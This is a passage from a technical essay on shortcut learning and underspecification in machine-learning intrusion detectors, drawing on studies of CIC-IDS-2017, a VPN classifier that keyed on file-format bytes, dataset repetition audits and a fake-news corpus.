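| Attack with the smaller feature flipped (−1, 3) | $-a$ | $9a$ | $8a$ | Alarm |

The larger feature supplies 90% of the score, and flipping it reverses the prediction. Its size affects the score twice, first through the gradient that sets its weight and again when the model multiplies the feature by that weight. A feature $k$ times as large as the other therefore supplies $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the score, which is 99% for $k = 10$. Longer training increases $a$ but does not change the proportions.

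If $x_1$ is the mechanism feature and $x_2$ the shortcut, this detector fails on altered attacks even though a detector with $w_2 = 0$ would have had the same accuracy. Training also produces the same detector on every run, so retraining it repeatedly and comparing the copies, as D'Amour and colleagues did, would reveal no disagreement.

The sizes may depend merely on units, because a duration in milliseconds is a thousand times larger than the same duration in seconds. Developers usually rescale features to a common spread, which would give each of these two features half of the score. But rescaling does not correct for duplicates. If nine features of equal size reflect one tool's habits and a tenth reflects the mechanism, all ten get the same weight and the tool's habits again supply 90% of the score. Flow data is prone to this problem because it describes packet sizes and gaps with several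 overlapping statistics each.

The preference can even outweigh accuracy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model one stable feature that was always right and an enlarged shortcut that was right only for most training examples. The model used the shortcut where it worked and memorised the remaining examples. Its training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser had not got stuck. They attribute this to a known tendency of gradient descent to approach the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. A large feature gives a large margin with small weights. The weights $(a, 3a)$ in the example above are also the maximum-margin solution.

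### Tied splits in decision trees

Scaling a feature has no effect on a decision tree, because tripling the feature just triples the threshold. The training algorithm chooses each comparison by purity, or how completely it separates the classes. The scikit-learn library's guide, *Decision Trees*, notes that making the best choice at each node does not guarantee the best tree overall.

In the two-feature example, the two possible comparisons tie on purity. In *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, a reply on the library's mailing list, Lemaître (2018) explained that the software examined the features in random order and kept the first of the tied ones. He mentioned a proposal to make the software always select the same feature, which would make the result reproducible but no less arbitrary.

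After the tree splits on either feature, both groups are pure, so it stops splitting and never uses the other feature. Even a tiny difference in purity makes the tree choose the same feature every time. For example, if a shortcut separates all 10,000 training flows and the mechanism feature gets one wrong because of a measurement error, the tree will use the shortcut on every run.

A random forest relies on more features, because its trees are trained on different samples and different subsets of the features. It is still sensitive to how many features carry each signal. If four shortcut features and one mechanism feature are equally predictive, about 80% of the trees will split on a shortcut. If an attacker changes all four shortcut features, those trees will outvote the ones that still recognise the attack.

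### Simplicity and availability

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive features and ignore more complex ones that would also help, even though large networks can combine features in complicated ways. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A single threshold separates the classes along a simple feature, while along a complex one the classes alternate in five or seven bands.

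Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled the values of some features across examples to see which ones the networks used. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect on the ranking, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

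Shah and colleagues found the same with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly using only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because all of them ignored the complex features. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that shortcut features in real data tend to be simple, which would explain why networks find them so often. This is the weakest step in their argument, since their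 own features were artificial and differed in complexity by design. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more rigorous account of the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity is one of several properties that can make a feature easy for a network to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, which they made more available by amplifying it. Because the two features were noisy and correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier relied partly on the shortcut. They therefore measured bias as how much more a network relied on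 the shortcut than the optimal classifier did.

With enough amplification, the networks preferred the less reliable feature. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, and the bias increased with the number of layers. Object size had a similar effect in images. A standard network that could classify by the colour of a circle or a square favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the subject does, which may be why networks learn them readily. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on birds in misleading surroundings.

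They found linear models nearly unbiased, which differs from the 1-to-3 example because their features were noisy. When each feature is sometimes wrong, only one set of weights minimises the loss, and a linear model can reach it whatever the scale of the features, because a smaller weight offsets a larger feature. If both features predict the label perfectly, many weightings separate the classes, and the scale of the features determines which one training approaches. Intrusion datasets on which classifiers score above 0.99 are closer to this noiseless case.

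Hermann and colleagues also proved that a wide network with one hidden layer and a standard nonlinearity favours the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof relies on several approximations, and the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also uses neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates the training of a very wide network as fitting a fixed set of patterns at different speeds. Shortcut features matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits first. These features still dominated the decision boundary when the researchers controlled the margin, so the maximum-margin tendency that Puli and colleagues describe is probably only one of several causes.

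### Where in a network shortcuts form

If a shortcut occupied one layer, developers could repair only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way by dividing four kinds of image network into six blocks each. In one experiment, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph. The digit was random in the clean data but matched the photograph's class in 127 of every 128 images in the skewed data. VGG-11 misclassified 7.2% of clean test images after training on clean data and 52.4% after training on skewed data. The error rate of ConvNeXt, a more modern network, rose from 1.9% to 11.6%.

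They then trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones, and measured how much of the extra error each block accounted for. No single block accounted for all of it. The blocks before the last one contributed most to encoding the shortcut, which means making it easy for later blocks to use. The location varied by shortcut, with the digit encoded mainly in the middle blocks and a link between hair colour and gender in portraits mostly in the fifth.

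In the main experiments, the final layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting, the loss of features that work on clean data. A final layer trained on clean data removed most of the extra errors, even when everything below it had learned from skewed data. The useful features were largely still present in the network, but the final layer trained on skewed data did not use them. However, these networks had already trained on a large photo collection, so they started with good features. A detector trained from scratch on one intrusion dataset may never acquire such features.

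The training method may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that the networks learned the colour before the shape. Adding noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches weakened it. They also proved, for a simplified model which assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, that computing each training step from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, whereas computing it from small random batches favours the core feature. Small batches do not always prevent shortcut learning, since Shah and colleagues used them to train networks that still ignored every complex feature.

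### A classifier that recognised VPN traffic by its file format

One well-documented case of shortcut learning is a neural network trained to detect virtual private network (VPN) traffic. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and routes it through an intermediary, and network operators sometimes want to know which connections use one. A research team trained the model on a public dataset, ISCX VPN-nonVPN, using each of the first 784 bytes of a recorded session as a feature. The team reported 100% precision and 99.9% recall for ordinary traffic, and 99.9% precision and 100% recall for VPN traffic.

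In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) reproduced the network and used their tool, Trustee, to extract a decision tree that imitated it. The tree contained only three comparisons, each on a single byte, and agreed with the network on every test case.

The first comparison checked whether byte 49 was at most 17. Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings to find out why this worked. Each began with 40 bytes of metadata from the recording software. In ordinary traffic, the metadata was followed by an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of machines on the local network. About 90% of the VPN recordings had no Ethernet header, so the fields after the metadata came earlier. Byte 49 was therefore part of a hardware address in ordinary traffic, but in most VPN traffic it was the transport protocol field. That field is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP,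 the only protocols the VPN traffic used.

The rule "at most 17" therefore compared a protocol code with a more or less arbitrary number between 0 and 255. If such numbers were uniformly random, about 93% would exceed 17. Two of the machines that produced ordinary traffic had lower values, 13 and 2, and the tree used another byte to correct for them. The missing header was an artefact of how the traffic was recorded, so none of this has anything to do with how a VPN works.

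A tree and a network can agree on test data while using different features, so Jacobs and colleagues altered the VPN recordings and ran the network again. They first changed only the three bytes the tree uses, making them resemble ordinary traffic, and then overwrote longer and longer ranges. The table gives averages over the two classes.

| Bytes altered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
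| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

The drop in scores should be measured from the starting value of 0.955, which is below the figures the original team reported. Altering the three bytes had no measurable effect on the network, although it would have made the tree misclassify every VPN session. The tree and the network had learned different rules that agreed on the whole test set. The network had redundant shortcuts, which is unsurprising because the missing header shifted every later byte.

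Altering the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, reduced average recall to 0.555, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that gives every session the same label. Lost shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because some of the altered bytes could carry legitimate evidence, such as packet lengths, and heavily altered recordings are unlike anything in the training data. But the first 64 bytes consist mostly of recording metadata and low-level headers, and altering them alone reduced F1 to 0.734. The tree also matched the network's score using just three bytes that have no connection to VPNs, so that score is not evidence that the network had learned anything about VPNs.

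Removing the Ethernet headers still leaves shortcuts in the dataset. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, used the same recordings for a different task, recognising which application had produced a packet. They started each input after the Ethernet header and masked the internet addresses. A neural network reached 93.6% accuracy. A boosted-tree model reached 93.3% using only the two port numbers, which identify the programs or services at either end of a connection, and a counter that TCP uses to keep data in order.

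When Cherepanov and colleagues masked the ports and TCP counters in the test data, the neural network's accuracy fell to 50.2%. A network they trained without those fields reached 91.1%. The rest of the packet therefore contained nearly enough information for the task, but the first network had come to depend on the ports and counters. The second network's accuracy does not show whether it used the behaviour of the applications or other artefacts.

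### Who decides which solution is intended?

A missing file header is clearly a shortcut. Other features are harder to classify, because the definition of a shortcut depends on an intended solution and on out-of-distribution tests that somebody has to choose. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they think people usually have clear expectations. They add that nobody can write down the intended solution to a complex problem, which is why people use machine learning.

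Researchers use several criteria to decide which correlations a model should avoid. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 publications and found that 44% objected to a correlation because it would not generalise to new data, 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, 28% because it was harmful, and 18% because a person would not use it. Some publications gave more than one reason. These criteria can conflict. For example, an analyst investigating an alarm would certainly look at the port number, but it is arguably irrelevant because it says little about whether a connection is malicious. Human reasoning is also a questionable standard when a model is meant to outperform people, as Geirhos and colleagues point out for medicine.

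Formal definitions try to identify shortcuts without relying on an observer's judgment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns predicting how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. In principle, anyone with deployment data could check this. But the first condition excludes the two-feature example. There the tool's timing always equals the mechanism feature during training, so it adds no information and is not spurious by this definition, even though a detector that relies on it misses every altered attack.

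Li and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed formal definition. Some researchers define shortcuts by failure under a change in the data, some by the lack of a causal link to the label, and some by sensitivity to tiny deliberate changes in the input. Their own definition is relative: for a given model, one feature is a shortcut compared with another. It uses pairs of inputs on which the two features disagree, where one feature has the same value for both inputs and the other does not. For each feature $k$, let $\Omega_k$ be the pairs that differ in $k$ but match in the other feature, and let

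$$S_k = \Pr(\text{same prediction} \mid \Omega_k) - \Pr(\text{same label} \mid \Omega_k).$$

A model that wrongly relies on feature $k$ separates pairs that belong together, which makes $S_k$ low. If $\alpha$ is the suspected shortcut and $\beta$ the other feature, the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

In the two-feature example, with all four types of flow equally common and the mechanism feature as the true label, the rule that uses only the tool's timing has $S_\alpha = -1$ and $S_\beta = 1$, so its bias is 1, the maximum. The bias is 0.5 for the rule that requires both features and 0 for the rule based on the mechanism. These values capture the degrees of reliance well, but the training data contains no pairs on which the features disagree, so nobody could compute the bias from it. Li and colleagues also prove that, if a perfect core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly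 between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature relative to it. By that standard, almost every imperfect model is a shortcut learner, and the term no longer distinguishes reliance on an artefact from ordinary error.

### Port numbers and times of day

If a detector relies on the port number or the time of day, and that pattern will hold where the detector runs, is it still using a shortcut?

The argument for letting a detector use incidental features is that its job is to predict. If password-guessing attacks on a company's remote-login service always arrive at port 22, because that is where the service listens, then ignoring the port discards useful evidence. If nobody at the company works at three in the morning, a login at that hour is suspicious. A detector that works from flow features has no access to the content of a connection, so strictly limiting it to features that reflect how an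 attack works would leave it with very little. Jacobs and colleagues also caution that a model may need only a handful of features because the problem is easy.

One reply is that people are bad at judging which features will stay reliable. Network operators used to identify applications successfully by port number, and a port-based classifier tested at that time would have performed very well. Cherepanov and colleagues recount that the method became unreliable as applications began to choose ports dynamically and to share them.

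A feature can also remain informative in deployment and still mislead, because its link to the label can weaken. Imagine a dataset in which every connection to port 22 is an attack, and a working network in which 1 in 1,000 is, compared with 1 in 100,000 connections overall. In that network, an attack is still a hundred times more likely on port 22 than on average, so the port would not count as spurious under the conditional-independence definition. Yet a detector that learned to raise an alarm for every connection to port 22 would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Jacobs and colleagues call the use of ports to recognise password-guessing attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 a likely shortcut.

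The definition is probably best read as saying that a feature is a shortcut relative to stated conditions, and that its strength matters as well as its presence. Someone must still decide which networks, period and attackers the detector is for. If there is an attacker, it helps to ask whether they could change the feature and still carry out the attack. Someone running a slow denial-of-service attack can change the timing of packets, but cannot finish the requests without releasing the server. Most attackers can also choose when to attack. They cannot choose the port of a login service, because the defender sets it, but legitimate users connect to the same port, so it does not distinguish them from attackers.

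## Datasets in which each attack has a single signature

A detector can learn to rely on packet timing only if timing distinguishes the attacks in its training data. In laboratory datasets, timing and many other incidental features often do, because the makers usually carried out each attack in essentially one way. The examples in each class of such a "single-signature" dataset therefore share one recognisable pattern. "Signature" here means that pattern, not a hand-written detection rule.

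### How one way of attacking makes many features perfect

Whoever carries out an attack must choose a tool, a target and settings, such as how fast to send requests and when to close the connection. Sharafaldin and colleagues listed five other programs that can guess passwords, including Hydra and Medusa, before choosing Patator for CIC-IDS-2017. They used four tools for denial of service from a single machine but labelled each separately, so each of these classes still contained one tool's traffic. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, note that the dataset's makers did not say whether they varied the tools' settings, and warn that a detector trained on one configuration may not recognise others.

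If these choices stay the same, the features that depend on them hardly vary within a class. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 requested the same web page, the default page of the Apache web server. The server therefore sent back a total within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows.

A feature that is constant within a class separates it perfectly if no other traffic has the same value. No benign flow in the dataset had a total response size of about 11,595 bytes, so a rule matching that size would detect nearly all the attacks without a false alarm. But the size depends on the page requested, so an attack on a larger page would evade the rule.

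One configuration can produce many such features. If 20 of the 80 features each separate an attack perfectly, the data cannot show which feature follows from how the attack works, just as in the two-feature example.

A random split then puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and test data. If a group contains $N$ nearly identical flows and 75% of the data goes to training, the chance that a given test flow has no near-copy in the training data is about $0.25^{N-1}$. That is 1.6% for a group of four and about one in a million for a group of eleven. Flood and colleagues classify this as a form of data leakage.

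Many real attackers probably run public tools at their default settings, so a detector trained on such data would be useful even if it recognised only those attacks. However, the response total of 11,595 bytes depends on the victim's web page as well as the tool, so the detector could miss the same tool at the same settings on another site. A developer could also write a rule to recognise one tool, and developers usually use machine learning to detect attacks that no rule covers.

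### The Heartbleed experiment

Jacobs and colleagues tested the effect of changing one of these constant features in Heartbleed, an OpenSSL attack that makes a server send back contents of its memory. They trained a random forest on 75% of the flows in CIC-IDS-2017, using 78 features, to classify each flow as benign or as one of 13 attacks. Because some attacks were very rare, they repeated training examples from the rarer classes until all classes were the same size. The forest detected Heartbleed in the remaining 25% of flows with perfect precision and recall.

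There were as few as three of those flows. Even if they had been independent, a detector with a true recall of 0.37 would detect all three about 5% of the time. Engelen and colleagues trained their own random forest on the original data, and its recall for Heartbleed was 0.67, also on a tiny test set.

The flows were almost certainly not independent. The timetable from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity lists a single 20-minute Heartbleed run, from one machine against one server. Engelen and colleagues counted 11 Heartbleed flows in the whole dataset. They also report that the flow-extraction program started a new flow after 120 seconds, even if the connection was still open. Jacobs and colleagues found in the recordings that the Heartbleed connections stayed open between requests. Twenty minutes contains ten periods of 120 seconds, so the 11 flows are probably successive pieces of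 one connection, or of very few. In that case, the random split put some pieces of an attack in the forest's training set and other pieces of the same attack in its test set.

The flows also look alike. Flood and colleagues found that the attacker's packets totalled 7,920 bytes in 8 of the 11 flows (72.7%). They attribute all the variation in the class to artefacts such as network faults, and after they corrected for these, every flow had the same value.

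To find out which features the forest used, Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree with Trustee, as they had for the VPN detector. The full tree had 899 nodes, so they kept only its most important branches. The first comparison labelled a flow as Heartbleed if the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When they removed this feature from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. This total was high because the Heartbleed connections had stayed open.

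They then ran 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed each connection as soon as the server returned data from its memory. The attacks still succeeded. The total time between packets was much shorter, while the largest packet was about the same size as before. The forest detected none of the 1,000 attacks, so its recall fell from 1 to 0.

These were 1,000 repetitions of one variation, so the result does not show what share of real Heartbleed attacks the forest would miss. Recording new traffic may also have changed other features, so closing the connection may not have been the only cause. But the new attacks exploited the same flaw with the same tool, and a detector that had learned to recognise Heartbleed should have detected at least some of them.

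### Why the forest missed every new attack

The new flows still had large packets, so a forest that relied only on the extracted tree's first comparison would have labelled all 1,000 as Heartbleed. The actual forest did not, so the tree did not fully describe it, although the two had agreed almost perfectly on the original dataset. Jacobs and colleagues' own experiment therefore contradicts their conclusion, drawn from the tree, that the forest identified Heartbleed by the largest packet alone.

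Packet size is also one of the flow features most closely related to how Heartbleed works, because the attack makes the server send back far more data than it received. An attacker could stay below the 12,000-byte threshold by requesting less data at a time, but these attacks did not. The forest missed them even though a relevant feature kept its value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A forest has to distinguish Heartbleed from all other traffic, and six features each do so perfectly in the training data. Each tree uses one of the six, chosen at random. Someone then changes the attack in a way that alters only five of the features. The trees that use the sixth, about one in six, still vote for Heartbleed, so a forest of 100 trees gives it about 17 votes and labels the flow as other traffic.

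Every attack with this change gets roughly the same 17 votes, so recall falls to zero rather than to one in six. If only two features had changed, about 67 trees would have voted for Heartbleed and recall would have stayed at 100%. Averaging many trees protects a detector only against changes to a minority of the tied features. Jacobs and colleagues identified only two features that separated the Heartbleed flows, so the number six is hypothetical.

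### An audit of seven datasets

Flood and colleagues looked for this kind of repetition in seven widely cited intrusion datasets, which together contain more than 65 attack classes. The datasets were CIC-IDS-2017, its 2018 successor, ISCX 2012, UNSW-NB15, TON-IoT, Bot-IoT and CTU-13. They could not read every flow, so they grouped the flows in each class by destination port and by the total bytes sent in each direction. They picked a flow at random from each group and examined its packets in the original recording to work out what had happened. They judged a class to lack diversity if one group, together with any closely related ones, made up more than a quarter of it.

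They found repetition in all seven datasets. All the denial-of-service attacks had fixed targets, which produced millions of nearly identical flows. In one part of CTU-13, a basic port scan accounted for 97.8% of the malicious flows. About 80% of the reconnaissance class in UNSW-NB15 used a single protocol, with very little variation between flows.

They also developed automatic measures of repetition. First they scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and used a clustering algorithm to divide each class into groups of similar flows. They then drew random pairs of flows from each group and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair,

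$$s(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert B \rVert},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the lists of feature values for the two flows. The similarity is 1 when the lists are identical or proportional. One measure is the average similarity across the class, weighted by the size of each group. The other is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95, taken from the group where this share is highest. Separately, they trained a random forest on each feature alone and recorded the best F1. The table gives their results for some of the classes in CIC-IDS-2017.

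| Attack class | Average similarity | Pairs above 0.95 in the most repetitive group | Best F1 with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, remote login | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Port scan | 0.99 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Denial of service, Hulk | 0.98 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Denial of service, Slowloris | 0.97 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Denial of service, GoldenEye | 0.95 | 68% | 1.00 |
| Denial of service, Slowhttptest | 0.88 | 53% | 0.96 |
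| Cross-site scripting | 0.78 | 48% | 0.93 |

The dataset's makers ran the scanning program in about 15 modes, but the port scans are nearly identical, probably because most modes send a tiny probe and receive little or no reply. Varying a tool's settings does not guarantee varied flow features. In the GoldenEye row, the traffic is fairly varied overall, but one feature still identifies the class perfectly.

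The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because clustering puts similar flows together and scaled features are never negative, so even varied data can score high. Flood and colleagues therefore applied the same measures to 12 datasets from ODDS, a collection for anomaly detection that consists mostly of real data from other fields. The average similarity was modestly higher across the 12 CIC-IDS-2017 classes large enough to measure (0.95) than across the ODDS datasets (0.86). The average share of near-identical pairs differed much more clearly, at 85% for CIC-IDS-2017 and 45% for ODDS.

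*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) uses a different measure, based on spectral clustering, and also finds that intrusion benchmarks are less complex than even simple benchmarks from other fields. The same researcher led both studies, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Flood and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria are subjective and that they did not ask the datasets' makers to check their findings. They also accept that low diversity is natural in some attacks, such as floods of identical packets.

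### Attacks that never succeeded

A single mistake in setting up an attack can remove almost all the variety from a class. Flood and colleagues found attacks aimed at closed ports in three datasets, including the file-transfer password guessing in CIC-IDS-2018 and the backdoor class in TON-IoT. A backdoor is hidden access to a compromised machine, which an attacker can't get through a closed port. The server refuses each connection in the same way, so the flows are nearly identical, and both classes scored 100% for near-identical pairs.

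Detecting failed attacks can be useful, but a classifier trained on these flows learns nothing about successful ones. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. Few of the researchers had examined the recorded packets.

Engelen and colleagues describe a similar case in CIC-IDS-2017. Infected machines in the botnet class tried to contact the computer that controlled them, which rejected about two in three attempts. Their random forest learned to treat packets that reject a connection as a sign of botnet traffic. When they relabelled the failed attempts and retrained the forest, the absence of those packets became an important sign instead. Recall for botnet traffic rose from 0.45 on the original dataset to 0.99 on the corrected one, though they had also corrected other errors.

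### Three features instead of a hundred

If one or two features identify an attack, a simple model should do as well as a sophisticated one. Flood and colleagues tested this with LUCID, the neural network for detecting denial of service that scored 0.997 on CIC-IDS-2017. They configured LUCID to use ten features from each of the first ten packets in a flow, or 100 values. They compared it with a random forest that used only three features of those packets: total TCP size, total packet size and duration.

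The forest also scored 0.997. Most of the errors in both models were on failed attempts to open a connection, and when those flows were removed, the forest scored 1.000. The failed attempts had made the task look harder than it was, which can make a more complex model seem worthwhile. Flood and colleagues call such variation artificial diversity because it comes from network faults rather than different ways of attacking. In CIC-IDS-2017, computers resent more than 15% of TCP packets, compared with a usual maximum of about 3%.

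LUCID's score of 0.997 is not evidence that packet-level detail is valuable, because a model without that detail gets the same score. This comparison does not show that LUCID is a poor detector, however. Flood and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would do in a more realistic setting, where the packet-level detail might be valuable.

### Detectors that make a single comparison

In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested an even simpler model on 17 security datasets, 14 of which contain network traffic. Their "one rule" classifier compares one feature with one threshold. They first removed the features they knew revealed the label through addresses or similar information. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random benign example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives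 1.

The clearest case was USB-IDS-1, a dataset of four denial-of-service attacks recorded under several defences. D'hooge and colleagues expected the defences to produce varied traffic, but a single comparison on the initial window size, a connection setting that usually has little to do with the attack, reached an AUROC of 0.999. They also report that with a random split, training on 1% or even 0.1% of the flows in the largest datasets barely lowered the scores, as one would expect if the flows are mostly near-copies.

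A simple rule may, however, work because the attack really is easy to recognise. One can test this by adding recordings of the same kind of attack from elsewhere. If the rule reflects how the attack works, it should remain accurate. D'hooge and colleagues ran the classifier on a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 and on a merged collection that also included related datasets from the same institute. The table shows the best AUROC for a single comparison.

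| Attack | Corrected CIC-IDS-2017 | Merged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from several machines | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Denial of service from one machine | 0.899 | 0.817 |
| Password guessing | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| Port scan | 0.955 | 0.865 |
| Botnet | 0.950 | 0.870 |
| Web attacks | 0.894 | 0.804 |

The best rule for detecting distributed denial-of-service attacks was almost perfect on one dataset and much weaker on three combined. Part of the decline in the table may be because D'hooge and colleagues also removed more suspect features from the merged collection. The rule for detecting password guessing lost very little accuracy, so either that attack is easier to recognise or the added recordings were similar to the original ones.

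On CTU-13 and another dataset, CIDDS-001, the classifier did no better than guessing once the researchers had removed the features that revealed the label. This does not mean that the attacks in those datasets are varied, because only 9 and 12 features were left, and their values overlapped almost completely between the classes. A single threshold also cannot isolate a narrow range in the middle of a feature's values. A random forest can, and Flood and colleagues, who used one on each feature, reached a perfect F1 on several parts of CTU-13.

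Two older datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, were harder for a better reason. Their makers supplied separate training and test sets instead of leaving users to split the data at random, and D'hooge and colleagues say the test sets include attacks absent from training. The best single comparison reached 0.82 on NSL-KDD and 0.78 on UNSW-NB15.

### A fake news corpus with the same problem

Single-signature data also occurs outside network security. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a corpus that researchers often use to train fake news detectors. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. The fake articles come from several sources, so strictly speaking only the genuine class has a single signature, but no publisher appears in both classes.

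A classifier given only each article's topic label achieved an F1 of 1.000, because the genuine and fake articles had different sets of labels. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Under an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training data.

When Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Removing the 1,000 most influential words as well lowered it only to 0.926. The classifier was using the publishers' house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays indicated genuine articles, while "video" and "featured" indicated fake ones. This style was spread across so many words that deleting the most obvious ones had little effect.

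The classifiers failed on a different corpus, LIAR, which consists of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Three models trained on the first corpus had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than a baseline that labels every statement genuine. Verma points out that the two corpora differ in format as well as source. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles in the first corpus about 415, so the poor results are not due to publisher style alone.

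A more powerful model did not solve the problem. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a language model that can represent much more of a text's meaning than word counts can. On the random split, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.999, higher than the word-based classifiers. Verma also tested the models on articles whose topic labels differed from those in the training data, and measured average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones. Average precision fell by 5.2 percentage points for the best word-based classifier and by 12.9 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's average precision was below the word-based classifier's in all five training runs, though Verma tested only one language model and did not tune its settings.

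Verma gives the same explanation as for the two-feature example. No publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a rule based on the publisher's style would score as well as a rule based on the truth, and the style is much easier to learn.

### Why rare exceptions go unnoticed

A dataset may contain a few attacks that were carried out differently and lack the usual pattern, but these have little effect on a detector's score. If they make up 1% of the attacks, a detector that misses all of them and catches all the rest has a recall of 99%. If it also raises no false alarms, its F1 is 0.995, which would look excellent in a published comparison.

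A small test set may contain no exceptions. If a share $q$ of attacks are exceptions and the test contains $n$ independently drawn attacks, the probability that it contains none is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.01$, the values are as follows.

| Attacks in the test | Expected exceptions | Chance of no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |

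With 200 attacks, the shortcut detector gets perfect recall 13% of the time. It makes at most two errors about two-thirds of the time, and a developer could easily attribute two errors to noise or wrong labels. It takes about 300 attacks to have a 95% chance of including at least one exception. A developer who examined every missed attack would have a better chance of noticing the problem than one who looked only at the score, because the missed attacks would all lack the same pattern.

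The calculation assumes that exceptions occur independently, as they might if many people attacked a network in different ways. In a laboratory, exceptions usually depend on whether the dataset's makers reran the attack with different settings. In CIC-IDS-2017, every Heartbleed connection stayed open between requests, so a larger random sample from the same recording could not have revealed that the forest would miss attacks that closed the connection.

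## How underspecification differs from overfitting

Underspecification and overfitting are different faults, though one detector can have both. When a detector fails on new traffic, many developers first suspect overfitting, which is usually remedied with more data. But more data from the same source would not have helped with Heartbleed or in the two-feature example.

### A gap between training and test scores

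Dive into Deep Learning defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution it comes from. It shows up as fewer errors on the training data than on an i.i.d. test.

An extreme case of overfitting is a detector that stores each training flow's addresses, ports, start time and label in a table, and guesses at random when a flow is not in the table. It classifies every training flow correctly. No test flow has the same addresses, ports and start time as a training flow, so if half the test flows are attacks, it classifies about 50% of them all correctly.

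| Detector | Training | I.i.d. test | Attacks with new timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of flow identities | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule based on the mechanism feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule based on the shortcut feature | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The i.i.d. test shows that the table of identities is useless. Neither of the two rules has a gap between training and test performance, yet one of them misses every altered attack. The pipeline could return either rule, so it is underspecified even though it does not overfit.

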